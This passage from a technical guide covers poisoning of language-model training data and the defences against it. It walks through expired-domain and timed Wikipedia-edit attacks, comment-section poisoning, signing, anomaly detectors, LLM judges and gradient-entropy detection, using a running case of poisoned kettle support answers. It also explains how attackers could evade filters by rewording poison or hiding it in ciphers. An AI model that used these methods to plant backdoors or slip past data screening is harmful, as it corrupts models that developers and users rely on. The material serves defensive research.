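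People were still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no content from them, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

Publishers can counter this by listing a hash of the content next to each link, so that the download program can discard anything that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues alerted the publishers, six datasets added such hashes, and the researchers wrote a hash check for the most widely used download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes. The NSA guide also recommends that publishers periodically download the content again and remove or flag whatever has changed.

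Websites also change for harmless reasons, and a hash check can't distinguish a poisoned image from one that the site's owner has resized. Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a set of 3.3 million images first downloaded in 2018. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) later measured changes in text using *RefinedGAW*, their collection of 122 million documents from German university websites. They publish the collection as links because it is unclear whether European law allows them to redistribute the text. In August 2026 they tried to recover a sample of 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDFs.

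| Content | Still downloadable | Original file unchanged | Extracted text unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned images, 2018 to 2023 | 88 per cent | 33 per cent | not applicable |
| RefinedGAW web pages, 2012–2025 to 2026 | 36 per cent | not reported | 5 per cent |
| RefinedGAW PDFs, 2012–2025 to 2026 | 40 per cent | 23 per cent | 8 per cent |

A strict check would have rejected 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. A "perceptual" hash, which ignores small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can craft images to fool it. For the PDFs, hashes of the original files would have accepted almost three times as many unchanged documents as hashes of the text. Text recognition software doesn't always produce the same output twice, and only 36 per cent of the unchanged PDFs yielded the stored text.

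A firm that needs a few thousand examples can largely avoid the problem by downloading the content once, hashing it and reusing its own copy. Later changes to the websites can't affect that copy. The first download is still a risk, even with a new dataset. The publisher of COYO-700M spent nearly a year collecting its images, so on the day it came out, 0.1 per cent of them were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than \$1,000 in total.

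### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself twice a month, and developers train on these snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a bad edit present when its article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The copying was regular enough that Carlini and colleagues could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would reach a particular article. An attacker could therefore edit the article just before it was copied, leaving volunteers little time to undo the change. The researchers called this frontrunning poisoning.

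According to the NSA guide, attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia in this way. That figure is the share of articles in which one well-timed edit would have survived into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They calculated the figure from the errors in their predictions and records of how quickly editors reverted changes to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022.

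An attacker would have to edit articles across the whole encyclopedia without hitting rate limits or bans to reach 6.5 per cent, which the researchers considered unlikely. But they allowed only one attempt per article and made cautious assumptions about timing, so an attacker targeting a few chosen articles might do better. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent.

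One countermeasure is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody knows when a particular article's turn will come. If editors take $\Delta$ hours on average to find vandalism and the copying takes $T$ hours, the share of articles protected against a randomly timed edit is about

$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}.$$

This is roughly 90 per cent with the researchers' figure of 2.5 hours for $\Delta$ and a snapshot spread over 24 hours. Another option is to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors made about 50 per cent of reversions within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day. Neither method helps with an edit that looks correct to editors, and both are weaker for articles that few people watch.

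The NSA guide tells users to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. A firm that wants a few hundred articles could also compare the snapshot with a later one and leave out any passage that editors have since removed.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies comment sections rather than Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a modern training corpus. The researchers used saved copies of web pages to avoid posting anything on real sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. A planted comment survived the extraction of the page's text in 71.9 per cent of cases, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the usual quality filters. Together, these rates give a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training data. An attacker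 who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting.

Hashes would not help here, because the comment was already on the page when it was copied, so every later check would match. The provenance record would also be accurate, but it would name the website rather than the commenter. For web-crawled data in general, the NSA guide suggests trusting a statement only if it appears on many different sites. Automated commenting could defeat that test by posting the same claim on thousands of sites. A firm that scrapes product pages would do better to leave out the comments or record each commenter as a separate source.

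### Signing tools and lists of components

Tools for signing models are more developed than tools for signing datasets. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a free program for signing models of any format and size. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explain that it works with an ordinary key pair, certificates, or Sigstore, an existing system for signing software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file in the model. The example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a user verifying a model through Sigstore has to state whose signature to expect. Otherwise, an attacker's own valid signature would pass.

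Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented the format's published specification in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The clearest sign of adoption is that NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, though this doesn't show how many customers check the signatures. In October 2025, the package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the program as alpha software. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for organisations that want to adopt signing in stages.

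Google described signing datasets as a future goal in April 2025, and *Sentry* (2025) presents a research system that authenticates both datasets and models. A firm can list the path and hash of every file in any folder and sign the list with general-purpose software, without waiting for a dedicated standard.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, including its datasets, licences and base model. CycloneDX, a format for listing software components, has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM. In practice, these lists tend to give little of the detail a defender most needs. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated such lists for public models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Every required structural field was present, but AI-specific documentation was limited.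 A firm may therefore receive a valid bill of materials that doesn't list its base model's training data.

Records are also missing for the compressed models that many people run. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, and a third party often does this. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Without that record, someone who repeats the compression may get a different file and be unable to tell whether the build environment or tampering caused the difference.

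Better records would solve much of this. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, but they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tried to rebuild matched exactly.

### Poison with a valid signature

A valid signature shows only that data has not changed since someone signed it, so the data may already have been harmful. Liu and Tsai make this point about compressed models, where a dishonest publisher can validly sign a backdoored file. The same is true of writer 31's answers. The firm registers the vendor as the source, computes the hashes with the false phone number already in the file, and signs the manifest. The reviewer sees 3,000 courteous answers from a known supplier and approves them, and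 every hash and signature is correct when training starts.

The NSA guide advises firms to consider asking suppliers for formal certification that their data contains no known compromised material. Because this covers only known problems, a vendor could give the certification in good faith while unaware that one of its writers is tampering with the data.

An employee with permission to edit and sign the data can poison it. If changes require a second approval, this employee needs an accomplice or a colleague who doesn't look closely. The log will later show who made the change, but by then the firm may already have trained a model on the poisoned data.

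## Screening the content of new training examples

The firm has to examine the text itself before a run to find poisoned examples like writer 31's, which arrive with valid hashes and signatures. It would normally run quick automatic checks on all 10,000 examples first and leave slower work, especially human review, until the end. The NSA guide tells organisations to sanitize their data before every fine-tuning run. It does not prescribe exact filtering methods and describes doing so as impractical while research is still developing.

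### Format and metadata

The simplest program reads the raw file and lists every line that lacks a prompt or an answer, is not in the expected language, or has an implausible length. It can also search for characters that a human reviewer would not notice, such as zero-width spaces or a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a", because either could serve as a trigger.

The NSA guide recommends checking that the metadata is complete and consistent before training. For the appliance firm, that means every contractor answer needs a writer's identifier, a date that fits the batch, and a product listed in the catalogue. A missing identifier may be a clerical error or a sign that someone inserted the answer after delivery.

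These checks raise few false alarms, and the reason for each alarm is obvious, but they catch only careless attackers. The 50 kettle answers all pass because they are in the right format and carry a real contractor's identifier.

### Exact and near duplicates

The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, so the easiest way to strengthen an attack is to repeat one example. A program can undo this by computing a hash of each example and keeping only one example per hash.

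*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports a test of duplicate removal on a database of images and captions that a model searches while answering, rather than on training data. One attack added the same image several times. Removing images with identical hashes left a single copy and made the attack much weaker. Another attack used a different image each time, and removing duplicates had no effect on it.

To find near duplicates, a program can break each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words and compare the two sets of runs, $A$ and $B$. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

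$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

"Please call our kettle helpline on 555 0142 today" and "You can call our kettle helpline on 555 0142" each contain seven three-word runs. They share five of the nine different runs, so their similarity is 5/9, or 0.56.

Comparing every pair of texts this way takes too long in a large collection. MinHash is a faster way to estimate $J(A,B)$. The program applies a hash function to every run in a text and keeps only the smallest result. The probability that two texts have the same smallest result is $J(A,B)$. If the program repeats this with 100 different hash functions, the two kettle sentences should match on about 56 of them. The program then needs to store and compare only 100 numbers per text, however long the text is.

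The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage pipeline for removing duplicates from pretraining data. Content hashes remove exact copies, MinHash groups likely near duplicates, and a slower comparison based on edit distance (the number of small changes needed to turn one text into the other) rejects wrong matches. Its developers accepted some false positives in exchange for high recall and speed. The appliance firm's 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs, few enough to compare without MinHash.

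Neither method detects a message repeated in different words. "If your kettle is faulty, ring 555 0142" shares no three-word run with either sentence above, so its similarity to both is zero. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, differently worded texts with the same meaning increasingly act as duplicates in training. An attacker could therefore repeat the same lesson without failing either check by having a language model reword one answer 50 times.

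Support data also contains many harmless duplicates, because hundreds of customers ask how to return something and get the same reply. The firm should record the size of each group of duplicates before removing the copies. Forty near-identical answers about returns are normal, but the firm should check a group of forty about a kettle it no longer sells.

The same kind of comparison can keep test questions out of the training data. The Beam developers removed any training document that contained at least 30 per cent of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item. Otherwise, a model may do well on a test because it has memorised the answers.

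### Content-safety classifiers

A content-safety classifier is a model that sorts text into categories such as violence, self-harm, sexual content or instructions for crime, and often gives a score. It would probably have caught much of the poisoned data used to train Llama in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because those examples were openly harmful, with compliant answers following harmful requests.

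A classifier for violent or abusive text would not flag insecure code, or polite responses such as the kettle answers and answers in German to English questions. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) concludes that detecting overtly harmful content is not enough to prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safeguards.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, assembled eight attacks that basic content moderation of the dataset does not detect. In some, each example is harmless by itself, but together the examples teach the model something harmful. In others, the harmful text is written in a cipher that the model learns during training. A classifier that judges one example at a time cannot detect the harm in either case.

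An appliance firm should also expect false alarms, because its transcripts often mention blades, burns and electric shocks, and an angry customer's message may look like abuse. The classifier is still worth running because it is cheap and catches material the firm would not want in its training data even without an attacker.

### Text anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector measures how much each example differs from normal text and flags the most unusual. The NSA guide recommends this kind of check before training. The check depends on poisoned examples looking unusual, which they do in some attacks.

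A very simple screen counts words. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) compared how often each word occurred in a suspect dataset and in an ordinary one, then flagged examples containing words that were over-represented in the suspect dataset. On a published backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples contained the invented word "BadMagick", the filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. It also flagged 3.6 per cent of the examples in the researchers' own clean dataset.

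They then tested the filter on data that carried a preference not detectable in the text, a setup related to subliminal learning. The filter flagged between 4.1 and 5.1 per cent of those examples, barely more than in clean data. Many of the flags were for irrelevant features, such as the formatting of code blocks.

Other detectors measure fluency, on the theory that a trigger phrase makes a sentence awkward. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoned inputs had lower median perplexity than clean ones on all three tasks, as measured with GPT-2, an old and small language model. A filter that removed the least fluent text would therefore mostly have removed clean examples.

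They also ranked the examples by loss, using a model that had already trained on some of the poison. They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. Loss separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it put the poison at the end that the filter treated as safe. Someone who knew this could have reversed the filter, but a defender facing an unknown attack does not know which end to inspect.

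More elaborate detectors start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then look for examples far from most of the data. *TAD-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such detectors, found that spam forms compact clusters while hate speech and offensive language are scattered among normal text. The same detector can therefore work well for one kind of content and badly for another.

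*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* reports the most direct test for an organisation that fine-tunes on contributed data. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset and ran three anomaly detectors. CVDD learns a description of normal text, DATE trains itself on small puzzles about words and sequences, and SIK converts embeddings into a form in which unusual texts are easier to isolate. The researchers ran each detector on the prompts alone, the answers alone, and both together, but gave an LLM judge only the complete pairs.

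The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high.

| F1 score | Prompt only | Answer only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0.000 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
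| SIK | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| LLM judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

In five of the ten settings, the detectors found no poisoned examples (the paper's text says "most" settings). CVDD did best when it checked only the answers, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388, so it missed about three in five poisoned examples. The researchers also set the detectors to flag 2 per cent of the texts because they knew that about 2 per cent were poisoned, whereas a real firm would have to guess the proportion.

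On prompts, DATE had a recall of 0.400 and a precision of only 0.020. The researchers had removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which may have left only about five distinct poisoned prompts. DATE flagging two of them would explain these figures. If so, the 100 poisoned examples shared five prompts, each with about 20 different answers. Counting repeated prompts would probably have drawn attention to them, if ordinary contributors rarely submit the same question. An attacker could avoid this by varying the prompts, but the firm should still run the count because it takes almost no effort.

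### LLM judges

An LLM judge takes an example and written criteria and returns a verdict or a score. It can assess meaning, which word counts and embeddings handle poorly, but it mainly checks for what the criteria mention.

The judge in the crowdsourcing test checked that each example suited the intended task, responded to the request, contained nothing harmful, exposed no private information, and made no attempt to bypass safeguards. It flagged 4 per cent of the poisoned examples, and fewer than 2 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The poisoned examples resembled ordinary contributions and did not obviously break any of the rules.

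Under those instructions, the judge also had to assess relevance separately from correctness and could not reject a reasonable attempt merely because the solution was wrong. This makes sense for mathematics homework, but a judge with the same instructions would approve a courteous answer that gives a wrong phone number. The judge also had to treat the whole example as untrusted and ignore any instructions inside it, a precaution worth copying because a contributor could otherwise write "approve this example" into an answer.

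Draganov and colleagues gave their judge a broader task. It read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and removed every example that matched one. On the dataset with the visible trigger word, it caught every poisoned example and also flagged 6 per cent of the others. The researchers attribute those extra flags to examples that were misaligned despite lacking the trigger. On clean data, the judge flagged 7.8 per cent of examples.

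The judge caught between 0.1 and 1.2 per cent of the examples with a hidden preference. When the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to promote, the figure rose only to between 1.4 and 5.8 per cent. The text of these examples reveals too little for a judge to detect this kind of poison reliably, so better criteria would not help much.

Knowing the attack helped a judge greatly when the text did contain a pattern. Draganov and colleagues tested this by mixing 1,035 examples whose answers followed a secret code with 1,035 ordinary multiple-choice questions. A judge given the attacker's codebook, which a defender will almost never have, removed every coded example and kept every ordinary one. On another dataset, about Israeli dishes, a judge that knew the attack caught everything, while the word filter caught nothing.

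The appliance firm knows what its own answers should contain, so it can give the judge the official helplines, the returns address and the warranty terms, and ask whether an answer contradicts any of them. The firm doesn't have to guess what an attacker wants, and the check would also catch honest mistakes. Nobody has measured how well this check works against poisoning.

Egler and colleagues used a judge to assess whole datasets instead of single examples. Their auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, could view the dataset one line at a time and then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. With access only to the data, it detected 23.1 per cent of malicious jobs at a 1 per cent false positive rate, and 43.1 per cent at a 5 per cent rate. These rates count jobs, so they don't measure how many poisoned examples the auditor could have removed. The false positive rates are also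 rough, because they come from 100 audits of only five harmless datasets.

In one of their attacks, 1 per cent of the examples were malicious and the rest were ordinary, and the researchers found it hard to detect from the data alone. This is partly because a small random sample will probably miss the poisoned examples. If an auditor opens 20 of the appliance firm's 10,000 examples at random, the chance that any of them is poisoned is under 10 per cent, so the firm would need to have the judge read every example.

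### Hardware code as a narrow domain

*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) screens training data for models that write hardware designs. Each example pairs a written request with code that describes a circuit. The poisoned examples contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious function hidden in the circuit.

Screening is likely to be easier for circuit code than for general conversation. Circuit code has a strict grammar, so a program can convert it into a graph that shows how data flows from one operation to the next. A Trojan needs some circuitry to recognise its trigger and some to do the damage, and both appear in the graph even when the names and comments look harmless. A false statement in a support answer has no comparable structure. Detectors for circuit code can also be trained on existing collections of known Trojans.

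SafeTune uses a neural network to estimate the probability of a Trojan from such graphs, and removes examples that score above a threshold. A separate model gives each written request a risk score based on signs such as Trojan-related terms and suspicious numerical conditions. A language model then writes several versions of the request, and SafeTune keeps the one with the lowest risk score.

Screening the training data reduced the attack's success rate only slightly, from 94 to 91 per cent on a fine-tuned Qwen model and from 96 to 94 per cent on a CodeLlama model. Attacks on one type of circuit, a serial communication port, still succeeded every time on both models.

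The paper's headline figures are much better, at 33 and 37 per cent, but they include a second defence that rewrites each user's request once the model is in use. Without data cleaning, that defence reached 37 and 40 per cent. Cleaning the data therefore lowered the success rate by only two to four percentage points, with or without the second defence. Cleaning did little harm, since the Qwen model solved the same share of a standard set of design problems whether or not its training data had been cleaned.

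Rezakhani and colleagues do not report their detector's recall or precision. It may have missed most of the Trojans, or caught most of them and left just enough to implant the backdoor. The second possibility would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that a small number of poisoned examples is enough. SafeTune is therefore weak evidence that poison is easier to find in a narrow domain, and it provides no evidence that structural screening alone makes the resulting model safe.

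The appliance firm can still use the idea because its domain is also narrow. A short program could extract every phone number, web address and price from the answers and compare them with an approved list. That would flag all 50 kettle answers, but it would miss an answer that tells customers to tape down a safety switch unless someone had written a rule about safety switches.

### What a flag is worth

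Suppose the firm has no such list and relies on a general screen with 90 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false positive rate, which would be excellent by the standards of the tests above. The screen catches 45 of the 50 poisoned examples, but it also flags 199 of the 9,950 clean ones. Only about 18 per cent of the 244 flagged examples are poisoned.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, a screen with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ has a precision of

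$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When $\pi$ is as small as 0.005, precision depends more on the false positive rate than on recall. Halving the false positive rate to 1 per cent would raise precision to 31 per cent, while perfect recall would raise it only to 20 per cent.

The table below applies some published results to the firm's data, with the hypothetical screen in the first row. The false positive rates for the two methods from the crowdsourcing test are estimated from their precision and recall. None of the rates in the table is guaranteed to hold for support answers.

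| Screen | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned examples caught, of 50 | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical screen | 90 per cent | 2 per cent | 45 | 199 | 18 per cent |
| CVDD on answers | 39 per cent | about 1.3 per cent | 19 | about 130 | 13 per cent |
| LLM judge, crowdsourcing test | 4 per cent | about 4.6 per cent | 2 | about 460 | under 1 per cent |
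| LLM judge of Draganov and colleagues, visible trigger word | 100 per cent | 6 per cent | 50 | 597 | 8 per cent |

The hypothetical screen has an F1 score of 0.31, lower than CVDD's 0.378 in its own test, although the screen misses 10 per cent of the poison and CVDD missed 61 per cent. Poison was about four times as common in CVDD's test, which made high precision easier to reach. F1 also gives a missed poisoned example the same weight as a false alarm. A firm that has time to read 244 examples should care much more about the five poisoned ones the screen missed than about the 199 clean ones it flagged.

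The firm cannot calculate its recall from a normal month because it doesn't know how many poisoned examples there were. It can measure recall by adding some marked test examples, such as answers with a made-up helpline, and counting how many the screen flags. It must remove them all before training. The result applies only to the kind of poison it planted. The NSA guide suggests that suppliers of data and models give similar evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works.

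### Human review

People first read the flagged examples, because those are the most likely to be poisoned. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones, since otherwise nobody will notice if the screen misses an entire type of attack.

If a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples contains at least one with a probability of about

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A random sample of 200 examples from the firm's unscreened data has a probability of $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or roughly 63 per cent, of containing at least one poisoned example. Reaching 95 per cent would take a sample of about 600. After the hypothetical screen has removed 45 of the 50 poisoned examples, a sample of 200 from the remaining data has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one of the last five. Random sampling can therefore show that a screen has failed badly, but it is a poor way to find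 the last few poisoned examples.

Records of who wrote each answer make the sample more effective. Suppose that the 3,000 contractor answers come from 60 writers with 50 answers each, and that all of writer 31's answers are poisoned. A reviewer who reads three answers from every writer will read 180 in total, and three of them are certain to be poisoned.

The reviewer must still recognise what is wrong. If reviewers recognise a poisoned example half the time, the chance that a random sample of 200 exposes the attack drops from 63 to 39 per cent. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) shows how much recognition can vary. The researchers gave 34 students sets of five texts, one of which contained a trigger, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. When the trigger was a general topic, the students did worse than guessing. When it was a sentence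 that clashed with the rest of the text, they found it up to 97 per cent of the time, but this fell to 44 per cent after the researchers smoothed the wording.

The students in that study knew that one text in each set was wrong. By contrast, six doctoral students in a small trial reported in *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) did not know whether any of the 100 film-review sentences they checked were poisoned. They had read the paper about the attack and had unlimited time, and two of them found the single poisoned sentence. The researchers draw no conclusions from such a small group. Draganov and colleagues thought their own poisoned examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether other reviewers would agree.

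A reviewer at the appliance firm who reads the kettle answers one by one will see good English and a plausible phone number, but can find the fault in seconds by checking the number against the official helplines. Grouping answers by writer or by product also helps, because the same unfamiliar number is easier to notice in ten answers than in one.

### Quarantine

Flagged examples go into quarantine, a store the training program cannot read, and stay there until someone reviews them. Each entry should record the original text, its hash and provenance, which check flagged it, and who decided what to do with it. A second person should approve any release from quarantine, as with other changes to the training data.

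The NSA guide tells organisations to check a dataset before taking it in and not to store suspicious data. But when data has changed since its publisher first listed it, the guide lets the publisher either remove it or flag it for further review. A separate quarantine with its own access rights serves the purpose of both instructions, because the suspect examples never enter the training store.

Deleting flagged examples immediately would be simpler, but it would destroy evidence. If the firm quarantines a suspicious kettle answer instead, it can trace it to writer 31 and find the other 49. Deletion also permanently removes good examples flagged by mistake, which tend to be unusual ones, such as a complaint in dialect or a question about a rare fault. If the firm deletes these every month, the assistant will get worse at the kinds of conversation it has seen least.

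Correcting an example makes sense when the fault is clear and the rest can be trusted. If a contractor has mistyped one digit of the helpline number, an editor can fix it and store the new version as a separate entry. The firm should not do this with writer 31's answers, because someone who has planted a false number may also have planted faults that the firm has not found, and the editor would leave those in place.

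It is usually sensible to hold a flagged example back and train without it. The hypothetical screen flags 244 examples, or 2.4 per cent of the data, and delaying the clean ones by a month will hardly affect the model. The firm can therefore set lower thresholds than it could if every flag meant deletion. When a reviewer confirms that an example is poisoned, the firm should also quarantine everything else from the same writer and any close matches under other names, even examples that passed every check.

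## Finding poisoned examples from the model's internal signals

The text of an example is only indirect evidence of what it will do to a model, as the subliminal learning experiments with number lists showed. A defender who can run the base model can also pass each example through it and measure the model's response.

### Activations and gradients

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Texts that the model treats alike tend to produce similar activations. The defender can get an example's activations by running the model on it, without any training.

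An example's gradient describes the change that training on it would make to the weights. For each weight, it gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. To screen data, the defender computes gradients without updating the weights, taking one example at a time so that a poisoned example doesn't blend in with the clean ones in its batch.

### Two methods from image recognition

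Both of the best-known older methods date from 2018 and were designed for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used a dataset of 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. In one attack, they added a grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled the pictures as birds. As few as 250 images poisoned this way could make a network misclassify about 90 per cent of test images with the pixel.

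Their defence assumes that the network learns to rely heavily on the trigger, so the poisoned images in a class shift its activations in a common direction. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes the activations $a_i$ of all images in one class and subtracts their average $\bar a$. The next step is to find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most and give each image the score

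$$\tau_i = \big((a_i - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender then removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images expected. In the researchers' tests, this often removed all the poisoned images, and the new network's error rate on marked images was within 1 per cent of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

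The method works reliably when the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$, are far enough apart. Tran and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

is sufficient, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is the most that either group varies in any direction. If 5 per cent of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart. At the appliance firm's 0.5 per cent they must be about $35\sigma$ apart. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, but the guarantee clearly becomes harder to meet as poison becomes rarer. A support dataset also has no classes, and the firm doesn't know how many poisoned examples to expect.

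Activation clustering starts from a similar observation. According to *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), a poisoned network puts a real bird and a marked plane in the same class for different reasons, and the difference is visible in the activations of its last hidden layer. The defender sorts each class's activations into two groups and checks whether one looks poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the sorting algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, and that the groups may not separate well when the trigger is subtle.

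Evidence on language models is thinner. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) cites earlier work in which spectral signatures had high detection rates on simple models of program code, but describes their protection against stealthier triggers as unclear. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful test of clustering on a larger model, applying a newer clustering method called CUBE to Llama-2-7B. CUBE caught at least 98 per cent of the poisoned examples in every test, but its recall and F1 scores imply that only 19 to 55 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On four datasets with no poison, it flagged 27 per cent of the examples on average.

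### GradSentry and gradient entropy

Zhao and colleagues' own method, GradSentry, scores each example separately, so it doesn't need to group examples. It computes the example's gradient for the output layer, the last set of weights, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is a large table with one row per vocabulary token. To save time, GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of the rows and columns.

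A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, rewrites such a table as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, a single pattern accounts for most of the update. If many are similar in size, the update spreads over many patterns. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$, divides each by their total to get shares $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$, and computes the entropy

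$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

With three singular values, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give $H = 0.64$, while shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give $H = 1.09$. GradSentry divides $H$ by its largest possible value so that scores run from 0 to 1. That value is $\log 3 = 1.10$ here and $\log 16$ in the real method. The two examples score 0.58 and 0.99, and the second is more suspicious.

To set the threshold, GradSentry draws a smooth curve of how the scores in the dataset are distributed. The curve should have one peak of clean examples at the low end and one of poisoned examples at the high end, and GradSentry flags every example that scores above the lowest point between them. If there is no clear pair of peaks, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

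Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mainly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one must teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger, so its gradient spreads over more patterns.

The tests covered four question-answering datasets, WebQA, FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, each with 3,401 to 5,000 training examples. There were four kinds of trigger: rare letter combinations such as "cf", a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and the whole prompt rewritten in biblical style. In the main tests, 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50 to 99.5 per cent of attempts.

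GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the resulting models never produced the attacker's output. Their accuracy was at most 1.7 percentage points below that of the undefended models, and in half the combinations it was the highest of any defence tested. CleanGen, which intervenes while the finished model writes its answers, also blocked nearly all the attacks, but on NQ it cut accuracy from about 75 to 33 per cent.

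A filter can bring the attack success rate to zero without finding all the poisoned examples. GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients, missed 35 to 39 of roughly 340 poisoned examples on WebQA, and the attack still failed every time. CUBE's models never produced the attacker's output either.

Perfect recall can also be misleading. When the researchers computed the entropy from some of the model's middle layers instead of its output layer, recall was still 100 per cent, but F1 fell to 18 per cent. Flagging every example in a dataset that is 10 per cent poisoned would give the same scores.

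With the output layer, false alarms were rare on three of the four datasets. The researchers measured them on datasets that contained no poison:

| Clean examples wrongly flagged | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 20.6 per cent |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06 per cent | 4.3 per cent | 33.8 per cent |
| CoQA | 0.06 per cent | 22.4 per cent | 43.2 per cent |
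| NQ | 0.6 per cent | 8.3 per cent | 8.8 per cent |

The appliance firm can't tell which of these datasets its own data resembles. If GradSentry caught all 50 kettle answers, it would also flag 6 clean examples for review at the FreebaseQA false-positive rate, or about 1,060 at the WebQA rate. In the first case 89 per cent of the flagged examples would be poisoned, and in the second 5 per cent.

### Would it catch the kettle answers?

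All of Zhao and colleagues' attacks had the same target. Each poisoned answer ended with an added phrase telling the user to click a malicious link. This may have made the poison unusually easy to find, because the gradient of the output layer depends on the length of the answer. As the researchers note, it has the form

$$\sum_t (q_t - e_t)\, h_t^{\top},$$

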